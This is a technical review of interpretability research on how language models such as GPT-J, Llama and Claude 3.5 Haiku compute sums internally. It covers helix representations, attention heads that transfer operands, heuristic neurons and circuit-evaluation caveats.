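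The evidence for the helix is stronger. When Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching on an operand in GPT-J, the fitted helix alone had 86% of the effect of the whole vector. The circles without the line had 82%, and a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix had 37%. Removing the helix hurt performance about as much as removing the whole vector. So GPT-J depends on the helix for addition, and mostly on its circles. For dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, the helix captured less of the effect than a general statistical summary of the same vectors, so GPT-J probably uses something else as well for these tasks.

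Correcting how a model stores numbers can also improve its answers. Kadlčík and colleagues found four numbers in the smallest Llama 3 model (0, 4, 977 and 999) that their probe misread, and adjusted those numbers' embeddings to fit the general pattern. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. When three models had given wrong answers, Štefánik and colleagues pushed the models' internal vectors towards the pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, this is evidence that later layers can read the format, but not that the models could have calculated the answer.

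OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05% of additions wrong, even though its number embeddings hardly follow the wave pattern and the probe did poorly on it. A model can evidently add well without circles in its embeddings, though they are common and useful.

Long numbers are harder to store this way. In a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, Štefánik and colleagues tried to read all the parts of a long number from the vector at its last token. They could read the group of digits just before the last one with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth group back. A component that took its input from that position alone would miss part of a very long operand, so it would need attention heads to fetch the earlier groups from their own positions.

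## Where in the network the sum is computed

In the prompt "43 + 28 =", with each number as a single token, the position of the 43 receives no information about the 28, because a token position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model can therefore combine the two numbers only at the 28 or at the equals sign, where it has to produce 71.

The models researchers have examined seem to combine the operands mainly at the equals sign. The early layers process each operand at its own position. A few attention heads in the middle layers then copy the operands to the last position, and the MLP layers above compute the answer from them.

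### Tracing the operands and the answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) found this route by activation patching in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They asked GPT-J, their main model, questions such as "How much is 43 plus 28?", with numbers up to 300. They patched every MLP and attention layer, one position at a time, between questions with different operands, and measured how much each swap changed the probabilities of the two answers.

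The swap had large effects in three places: the first MLP layer at the operands, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last position. A layer could have a large effect because its output holds either the operands or the answer. To tell these cases apart, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of sums with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping an output that holds operands mixes numbers from two different sums and can still affect the answer, while swapping one that holds only the answer replaces 32 with 32 and should have no effect.

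The pattern of effects was much the same in both tests for the attention layers, but it differed for the late MLP layers. The table shows what share of the total effect of all GPT-J's MLP layers, across all positions, came from the second half of those layers at the last position. It includes two tasks that need no calculation.

| Difference between the two prompts | Share from late MLP layers |
| --- | --- |
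| Different operands, different answers | 40.2% |
| Different operands, same answer | 4.4% |
| Different numbers to look up in the prompt | 8.7% |
| Different subjects of a factual question | 4.2% |

In the look-up task, the prompt gave the number of each of two things Paul had, then asked about one of them. The late MLP layers mattered little here even though the answer was a number, so they are not simply where GPT-J produces numbers. Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-7B gave similar results to GPT-J on arithmetic. When the answer stayed the same, the late MLP layers' share fell from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia-2.8B and from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA-7B.

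This is good evidence that the answer first forms in the late MLP layers, but the location is rough because half of a network's MLP layers contain many neurons. Stolfo and colleagues examined layer 19 more closely, ranking the 4,096 values in its output by their effect on the answer. The top 400 values for sums written in digits overlapped by 50% with the top 400 for sums written in words. The overlap with number look-up was 22–23%, and the overlap with factual questions was no higher than chance.

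The late site also developed with training. Pythia-2.8B at first did poorly on three-operand problems, and its late MLP layers accounted for 13.5% of the effect. After further training on such problems, it got about 40% right, and those layers' share rose to 24.7%. But more than half of that share remained when the answer stayed the same, so these layers were probably still handling operands as well as producing results.

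### The heads that matter

Stolfo and colleagues treated all the attention heads in a layer as one unit. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, patched the 1,024 heads of LLaMA2-7B one at a time. They removed the calculation from each prompt but kept the sentence's form, changing "42 plus 34 is equal to", for example, into "42 nothing 34 is equal to".

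Fewer than 5% of the heads notably affected the score of the right answer, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Some attended mainly to the operands and others to the operator. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by around 70%, while ablating randomly chosen heads changed it by no more than about 2%. Ablating the same heads also lowered accuracy on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, from 34.7% to 11.8%. Without these heads, the model completed "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172" with a 3 instead of an 8.

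Zhang and colleagues then trained only 32 of the heads, about 1% of the model's parameters, on mathematical word problems. Accuracy on SVAMP rose to 55.8%, compared with 50.3% when they trained the whole model. On GSM8K, a harder set, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 27.4% when they trained the 32 heads and to 24.6% when they trained the whole model. Training the whole model lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 46.0% to 40.5%, but training the 32 heads left that score about the same.

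Training the heads is evidently a good way to improve the model, but this is weak evidence about where the model calculates. Word problems also require reading and planning, and a head that brings the right numbers to the last position helps with both. Comparing the result with training 32 random heads would be more informative than comparing it with training the whole model.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, found even greater concentration in the original Llama-7B. They switched off each of its 1,024 heads in turn and gave the model 1,600 two-digit problems. Only three heads lowered overall accuracy by 10 percentage points or more, and they affected different operations:

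| | All heads on | Layer 17, head 22 off | Layer 14, head 19 off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 96.8% | 42.9% | 92.5% |
| Subtraction | 94.4% | 72.3% | 93.2% |
| Multiplication | 56.6% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Division | 51.4% | 48.2% | 13.8% |

Yu and Ananiadou suggest that these heads store what the model has memorised about single-digit calculations. They base this on finding that switching off the most important head harmed accuracy about as much on one-digit problems as on longer ones, and about as much on digits that depended on a carry as on digits that didn't. A head that only fetched digits would produce the same pattern, because all these problems need their digits. But such a head should be as important for multiplication as for addition, and head 22 in layer 17 is not. It may pass on the digits in a form that suits addition and subtraction, or it may pass on information about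 which operation to perform.

They also looked for the MLP neurons that produce the answers to one-digit additions and subtractions. For each problem, they picked the 99 neurons in layers 17 to 31 that contributed most to the answer. Switching these off reduced accuracy to zero, while switching off the roughly 165,000 other neurons in those layers reduced it by only 3.9%.

The researchers picked a new set of neurons for each problem, so these neurons may not form a single small calculating unit. The most important neuron for 3 + 5 raises the scores of "8", "eight", "VIII" and the French and German words for eight. Such a neuron helps the model output the answer 8, but it may not help compute the sum.

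### A late and brief transfer

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little communication between positions Llama-3-8B needs to compute a sum by removing as much of that communication as they could. They used sums of three numbers between 0 and 100, which the full model got right 99.4% of the time.

The researchers first kept the early layers from combining the operands by replacing the vector at each position with its average over many prompts that had the same token there. The averaged vector for 43 could still encode the number and the fact that it was in an addition problem, but it held no information about the other numbers in that particular sum. The model could still add accurately when this was done in the first 15 of its 32 layers, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers included the sixteenth.

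Next they let only the last position read from the others, and only in the next two layers (15 and 16, counting from 0). In the remaining 15 layers, the last position could no longer read from the others. All positions could still attend to the marker at the start of the text, which models need for other reasons. This stripped-down model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Removing 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers as well left accuracy at 95.5%. Three of the important heads attended to the first, second and third operand respectively.

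Llama-3-8B can move all three numbers to the last position within two layers and add them there, so it doesn't need to add the first two at an earlier position and pass on the result. The full model also depends on this transfer. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the others in layer 15 but left everything else intact, performance fell sharply on every type of problem they tried.

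The results were less clear-cut in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which needed seven or eight layers for the transfer and whose stripped-down versions kept only 60–65% of the correct two-number additions. Even in Llama-3-8B, some of the listed components may not contribute. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to investigate ten components of the circuit. The agents recovered the main pattern of heads transferring operands, but some of the components were causally redundant.

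### Checking a sum without calculating it

If a model has an arithmetic component, one would expect it to use that component both to solve sums and to check them. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, tested this with four small models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read a worked solution to a word problem and had to judge whether it was valid. Every sum added two single-digit numbers to give a two-digit result, and all four models could do these sums perfectly.

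In some solutions, the equation and the final answer disagreed, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models' average accuracy at spotting these errors ranged from about 60% to 99%. They did much worse when the same wrong number appeared in both the equation and the answer. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the weakest, was right on only 12% of these solutions, although it could calculate 5 + 8 without difficulty.

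The models mostly checked whether the two written numbers matched. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this check to "consistency heads" in the lower and middle layers, which attend strongly from one number to the other when their digits agree. Probes could read the correct result only in higher layers, where most of the circuits for calculating it were also located, so the check took place before the model had computed the result.

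The researchers then supplied the missing connection by adding the residual stream from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, taken at the first digit of the written result, to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the self-contradictory solutions. The model already contained the information needed for a proper check, but in a place the checking heads could not access.

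This is a serious problem for the idea of an arithmetic component that the rest of the network can use. Within a forward pass, information moves through the layers in one direction, so a head in layer 12 can't use a result that first appears in layer 22, even at a later token. The model can avoid this limit by outputting the result, which then becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. It could also check the sum in later layers, but these four models had apparently not learned to do so. Larger models may have, and the experiment tested only the easiest sums.

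### From a location to a component

Finding a circuit for one kind of prompt does not guarantee that it will work for another. Mamidanna and colleagues tried their stripped-down version of Llama-3-8B on several wordings of two-number addition:

| Form of the prompt | Full model's accuracy | Share of its right answers that the circuit kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbols, as in "43 + 28 =" | 96.2% | 85.4% |
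| "The sum of 43 and 28 is" | 100% | 100% |
| A word problem about cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| A short Python program | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Llama-3-8B's late layers could be doing the same addition in all four cases, despite the failures in the last two rows. In the Python program, the numbers first appear as the values of variables *a* and *b*, and the model has to connect *a* + *b* with those values. This may require communication between earlier positions that the circuit lacks. Because the circuit also includes the route to the late layers, its failures don't show whether the addition itself differs.

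Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by finding a separate circuit for each form of addition in a version of Llama-3.1-8B. They varied either the number of operands or the wording, and compared five pairs of variants. In three pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant, while in the other two only one circuit did. Circuits transferred between variants more consistently for addition than for most of the other tasks they studied, which supports the idea that the forms of addition share some machinery.

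But they also found that one faithful circuit can contain several mechanisms. A single circuit found using a mixture of sums and questions about which object was in which box had a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found using sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than a model with everything ablated. So if different sums rely on different mechanisms, a search for a single addition circuit could combine them without any sign of this in the score.

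The result also depends on the method of ablation. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of keeping the operands apart in the early layers, including blocking attention between them, and the model got every answer wrong with each of them. They argue that these methods failed because they put the model in a state it never normally encounters or removed general preparation that it needs. Their explanation is plausible, but they would have found no late transfer with any of the other methods.

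Most of this evidence also concerns only sums that the models get right, since researchers usually discard the rest before measuring a circuit. If a model drops the carry and answers 61 to "43 + 28 =", a circuit that answers 71 gets the sum right but leaves out whatever caused the model's mistake.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers. Its clearest case is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "Courtney gave a bone to" with the right name. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956 with one method of ablation and 0.644 with another. With the first method, it agreed with the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

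They also included subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B. The subtraction circuits matched the full model almost perfectly on the usual average score, but the model got only 56 of the 1,000 test problems wrong, so it is hard to judge how well the circuits explain errors. They left out addition because the model made only seven mistakes. Longer sums would produce more errors to explain, but the circuits described here come from sums whose operands and answers are short, usually a single token.

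## What the neurons compute

Once information about both operands of a short sum has reached the equals sign, the late MLP layers compute the answer, but researchers disagree about how. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into two camps, one arguing that models use an algorithm and the other that they use heuristic pattern matching. Kantamneni and Tegmark are in the algorithm camp, and Nikankin and colleagues are in the heuristic camp. A study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a mechanism that resembles both.

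### Weak rules that add up

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the circuit for each operation in Llama3-8B. Addition, subtraction and division each needed only six of the model's 1,024 attention heads, with a faithfulness of 0.96 to 0.98. Multiplication needed 20 heads and reached 0.90. Three heads appear in all four circuits. One copies the first operand to the last position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second operand.

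They then patched individual neurons in the late MLP layers and kept the 200 per layer with the largest effects, 3,200 for each operation. For each neuron they recorded which pairs of operands made it fire, and which numbers it made more likely when it did. Many of the neurons followed simple rules:

| Type of rule | The neuron fires when | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | sums from about 240 to 270 |
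| Remainder | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal operands | both operands are the same | in subtraction, raises the score of 0 |
| Several results | the result is one of two to four numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to only one operand, so they can't favour the right answer directly. They seem to pass information to later layers instead.

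The researchers matched neurons to rules automatically, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons fitted at least one rule. The matching was fairly loose. For a rule that covers k problems, the program took the k problems that activated the neuron most and required about 60% of them to fit the rule. For a narrow rule, such as a result between 150 and 180, 60% is far above chance. But a rule like "the first operand is even" covers half of all problems, so a neuron that fired at random would score about 50%.

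To see how weak rules can produce an exact answer, take 226 − 68 = 158. One real neuron, in layer 24, fires for differences between 150 and 180. Suppose three others fire as well: one for even results, one for results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and one for results with a 5 in the tens place. (These three are made up, but they are of types that the researchers found.) If each neuron adds 1 to the score of every number that fits its rule, the leading candidates get:

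| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 | Tens digit 5 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all four. Without the tens-digit neuron, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. The real model has many more overlapping rules, so losing one usually matters less.

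Nikankin and colleagues tested this picture by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It generally fell less on other problems. In another test, they used each problem's operands and correct answer to identify the rules that should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

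This is good evidence that the neurons matter for the problems they respond to, but weaker evidence that they form a loose collection of rules. A network that added by an exact algorithm could also have neurons that respond to particular kinds of answer, and switching them off would make those answers wrong too.

On problems with operands up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. To find out why it sometimes fails, the researchers compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more neurons with matching rules on average, so a shortage of rules can't explain the failures, but together those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. Some neurons don't fire for problems that fit their rule, and others give the right answer only a small boost.

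Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, also conclude that failures come from how strongly neurons fire, not from which neurons are present. They looked for heuristic neurons in three Llama 3 models, using arithmetic problems written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. A compact set of neurons was important in all three forms and mostly followed the same types of rule in each. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

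The repair is less impressive than it sounds because the two runs had the same operands, and late neurons in the successful run already held information about the right answer. The result shows that later parts of the network can use this information whatever the form of the question, but not what went wrong in the failed run. The cause could be anything earlier in the network, including how the model processed the problem.

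### How the heuristics develop in training

Saved copies of a model might show whether a calculating part formed suddenly. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training to the end, at step 143,000, and found that the finished model's neurons had acquired their rules gradually. At each stage, the rules that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign that the model had switched from another method.

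"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the heuristics emerged steadily rather than abruptly. But the study begins at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint that did well at arithmetic, which is after any jump would have happened. It shows that the mechanism kept developing once the model could do some sums, though the first useful heuristics could still have appeared quickly. Pythia-6.9B was also poor at arithmetic, getting only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right even at the end of training.

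### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way models store numbers rather than from individual neurons. They propose that GPT-J adds two numbers below 100 by the Clock algorithm, in four steps:

1. GPT-J stores each operand as a helix (circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a line) at the operand's own position.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
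3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 use this helix to raise the score of the answer.

To add 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, where 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°, add their angles. The sum is 540°, which is the same point as 180°, the angle for numbers ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, and these add up to 342°, the angle for 95.

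To test whether the model builds a helix for the sum, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to the vectors at the last position and patched the fitted version into runs on other sums. In GPT-J, this was very effective at restoring the right answer. At some layers, a helix with nine terms did better than a general 27-dimensional statistical summary of the same vectors. Results were also strong in Pythia-6.9B. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix worked well for the operands but considerably less well for the sum.

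That exception is awkward because Llama3.1-8B is the best of the three at adding. It got 98.0% of the 10,000 possible sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that its different type of MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two values, lets it use other methods. In a blog post about the work, Kantamneni adds that models probably combine several algorithms.

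In GPT-J, patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these heads carry the operands, five carry the finished sum to the output, and four do some of both. Patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers had 95% of the effect of patching them all. Neurons before layer 19 respond mainly to the operands, while neurons from layer 19 on respond mainly to the sum and directly affect the output.

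Kantamneni and Tegmark then tried to describe individual neurons. They kept the most important 1% of neurons, about 4,600, and replaced the rest with their average values. GPT-J still got 80% of the test sums right. Next they replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula made of waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods as the helix. GPT-J then got roughly 60% of the sums right, about 75% of its performance with the real neurons.

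A substantial part of the behaviour is unexplained even in GPT-J, and the larger gap is in the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that helices for the operands go into the middle layers and that a helix for the sum comes out, but they could not isolate the calculation in between. They suspect that the model uses the Clock, the method based on trigonometric identities that Nanda and colleagues described in small networks. But the Pizza method also starts from numbers on circles, so finding circular representations of the operands and the sum doesn't establish that the model uses the Clock.

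### A rough estimate and an exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the MLP layers, made of 30 million units called features, which are usually easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features affect each other and the answer. They then tested parts of the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

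For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The numbers ending in 5 near 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. The model can therefore pick the right one from a rough estimate, as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

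Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path "lookup table" features. The one for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. The model needs this step because a simple neuron can't pick out only the sums ending in 5 in one step. Suppose a neuron adds up one input from each operand and fires when the total is above zero. If it fires for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, the four inputs together are above zero. The same four inputs make up 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, so at least one of those totals must also be above zero, and the neuron fires for a sum that ends in 4 or 6. A model can get round this limit by detecting particular pairs of digits first and grouping them by their result in a later layer. Llama's neurons can avoid the limit because they multiply two values.

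The tests in the original model mostly supported the two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98. It kept the right tens digit, but the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the final 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

The researchers say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among those successes. Even in these examples, the replacement features only approximate the original model. The account is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add in this way, but it does not show how the model handles all two-digit sums.

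#### The same features in other texts

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical observations in which each measurement period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where a period had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45. It was also active in a table of costs that rose by a steady amount each month.

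A more surprising case comes from a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 was active, along with four others from the simple sums. These combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding.

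The result of a sum can also be an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but other features detected that the expression continued and led the model to multiply 9 by 3 and answer 27.

These are a handful of examples, and only the *Polymer* case includes an intervention. They still matter for the search for an arithmetic component, because a part that adds any two suitable numbers would help with the year of a journal volume, while a memorised list of written sums would not.

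#### The model's description of its method

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it got the answer. It described column addition, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 is carried and added to 3 and 5. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, with a rough estimate of the sum instead of a carry.

The model's description is right that it combines the final 6 and 9 exactly, but wrong about how it gets the tens digit. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method, while it learned to calculate because training favoured any internal method that led to the right answer. A model's description of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates within a forward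 pass.

### Are these the same mechanism?

Rotation describes the two-path method in geometric terms. Suppose the model's angle for 36 + 59 on the circle of period 100 is 331° instead of 342°, so that it points to 92. The circle of period 10 still points to numbers ending in 5, so 95 remains the best match.

Circles can also produce heuristic neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is the cosine of the angle between the sum and 5 on the circle of period 10. The input is 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and lower for the rest. If the neuron fires only when the input is above 0.9, it detects sums ending in 5. Similarly, a neuron with period 2 can detect even sums, and one with period 100 can detect sums in a broad range, although it would also respond to sums 100 higher or lower.

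There is some direct evidence that the descriptions overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found that the addition neurons shared between tasks form clusters, each of which computes the sum for a different Fourier period. *Modular Arithmetic* found rules like those in Nikankin and colleagues' list among neurons in the circuits for separate digits. For example, one neuron in the units-digit circuit responds to even results. The paper suggests that heuristic neurons may be small pieces of digit-by-digit circuits rather than an alternative to them, but describes this as a preliminary finding from a small study.

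But the helix doesn't account for every heuristic. For example, none of its four periods can pick out differences divisible by 8. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but consider them only part of a more varied mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some important neurons in Llama3-8B behave differently from those they found in GPT-J.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies examined different models. Fu and colleagues point out that a network can add single-token numbers by several strategies. The rotation account is most convincing for GPT-J, the heuristic account was worked out mainly in Llama3-8B, and the two-path account comes from a model whose weights are not public. The studies behind the rotation and heuristic accounts both tested GPT-J, but under different conditions. It got 23% right when Nikankin and colleagues gave it bare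 sums of numbers up to 300, and 80.5% right when Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and told it to output only a number.

### What their mistakes should look like

If the accounts describe different mechanisms, they should predict different mistakes. The rotation account predicts errors of exactly 10, which made up nearly three quarters of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether dropped carries could explain the answers that are 10 too small. If they did, these errors should be especially common when the last digits of the operands add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference. They think the problem arises when the model turns the helix into an answer. GPT-J's scores for the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score well. The scores also tend to fall as numbers get larger,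 which would explain why answers are more often too small than too large.

The two-path account predicts the same mistake whenever the rough estimate is off by more than 5. If the last-digit path fails instead, the answer should be about the right size but have the wrong last digit. GPT-J's errors don't distinguish the rotation account from the two-path account, but they suggest that the model's last digits are more reliable than its estimates of size.

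A collection of heuristics could produce almost any pattern of mistakes, depending on which rules are weak. For 226 − 68, losing the rule for the tens digit leads to answers that are off by 10 or 20, while losing the rule for even numbers makes 153 tie with 158. Nikankin and colleagues measured how strongly the neurons supported the right answer, but did not use the neurons to predict which wrong answer the model would give. Their account is consistent with GPT-J's mistakes, but it doesn't explain why errors of 10 are so common.

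Other evidence suggests that the quality of the circles matters. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier work that predicted the accuracy of a model's arithmetic from how closely its representation of the answer followed sine waves. Feucht and colleagues found a mistake that circles naturally produce. When they inserted the internal sum from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model became more likely to answer 14, but also 114, which is at the same point as 14 on every circle in GPT-J's helix.

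### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

In the loosest sense, every neural network is an algorithm, because a computer runs it as a fixed series of multiplications and additions. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that this doesn't fit what mathematicians and computer scientists usually mean by the word. It proposes to compare sizes instead. A program P has a succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

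size(A) ≤ f(size(P)),

where f is a function that sets how short the description has to be. Networks with arbitrary parameters should not be expected to have one. If a trained network does, someone can explain what it does without listing its parameters.

By this standard, it doesn't matter that a method consists of many small rules. A network could have just 35 detectors, one for each possible remainder after division by 7, 8, 9 and 11. No single detector can identify a number, but together they identify every whole number below 7 × 8 × 9 × 11 = 5,544, because no two of those numbers leave the same four remainders. Remainders are also easy to add. For example, if a leaves 5 after division by 7 and b leaves 4, their sum leaves 2. The network would consist entirely of "heuristics", yet it would add perfectly whenever the sum is below 5,544, and its method can be described in a few sentences.

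*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows how something similar works in small networks. In a simplified version of the network, the contribution of one neuron to the score of candidate j for the sum x + y is proportional to

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos ω(x + y − j) + 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)].

Here ω sets the neuron's frequency and φ is its phase, which shifts its wave. Only the first term in the square brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on the phase and can make a single neuron favour wrong answers. But if four neurons of equal strength have phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, those two terms cancel exactly and only the first remains. With enough neurons, spread evenly over phases and frequencies, the right answer gets the highest score. The researchers call this majority voting. It is also an algorithm, because one formula describes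 all the neurons and explains why their errors cancel.

A model that uses a "bag of heuristics" could still be implementing an algorithm. That depends on whether the rules fit together systematically enough to cover every case, including pairs of numbers that were not in the training text, and whether a short description predicts which neurons fire and how strongly. Unsystematic gaps in the rules would be evidence against an algorithm in a way that individual mistakes would not.

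Small networks for modular addition come closest to meeting this standard. GPT-J meets it in part. Formulas with four periods preserve about three quarters of what its most important neurons do, but the description still lacks the step that combines the operands. The evidence is weakest for Llama3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues identified the kind of rule that most of its important neurons follow, but nobody has found a short description of the whole set, and some neurons don't fire for all the cases that fit their rule. This could mean that Llama3-8B has no algorithm for addition, or only that researchers haven't found it. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they could look only for patterns that people recognise.

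Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add two-digit numbers by estimating the size of the sum, looking up its last digit and combining the two. This short description covers every two-digit sum, so it is reasonable to call the method an algorithm if the model uses it as consistently as the published example suggests. But it would be an algorithm for bounded arithmetic, because the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum however large the numbers are. That allows an error of about 5% for a sum near 100, but only 0.0005% for a sum near a million. To add longer numbers, a model would have to apply the method to a few digits at a time and pass information between the pieces.

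## Is the machinery shared across tasks and specific to arithmetic?

The best candidate so far for an arithmetic component is a group of 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B while studying questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model answers these questions by addition (here, 6 + 8) rather than by moving around its circular representation of the months.

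### From August to February

The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock, with questions going up to two full cycles ahead (24 months, 14 days or 48 hours). They also gave it ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The model got 97% of the sums right, compared with 65% of the month questions and 71% each for weekdays and hours.

The model's mistakes are evidence against the idea that it uses a circle to add months. On a circle, four months after November is no harder to find than four months after January. If the months are numbered from 1 for January to 12 for December, each question involves adding a number of months to the starting month's number. The model was always right when this sum was 12 or less, but only 68% of the time when it was between 12 and 24, and 31% when it was higher.

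To find the calculation itself, Feucht and colleagues used a refined form of activation patching called distributed alignment search. Ordinary patching may replace the whole vector at a token position, here 4,096 numbers, and with it everything the model holds there. Distributed alignment search looks for a few directions in the vector that carry one particular quantity. Suppose one prompt asks for two months after April and another for six months after October. If the researchers know which directions hold the starting month, they can copy only those from the October prompt into the April one, and the model should answer December, two months after October. In symbols, the new vector is

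h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where h₁ is the vector from the run that they change, h₂ is the vector from the other run, and R is a matrix with one column for each direction. A program adjusts R, leaving the model's own parameters alone, until the swap produces the expected answer as often as possible.

The researchers trained R on 3,584 prompt pairs for each task and tested it on 512 others. They needed at most 16 directions. The table shows how often the swap worked at the last token position in layer 18, just before and after that layer's MLP.

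| Questions | Starting point, before | Amount to add, before | Answer, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 points, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs. The evidence is less clear for sums, where the model may have begun to merge the operands a little earlier. The researchers also looked for the circle of months at the last position and could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had formed.

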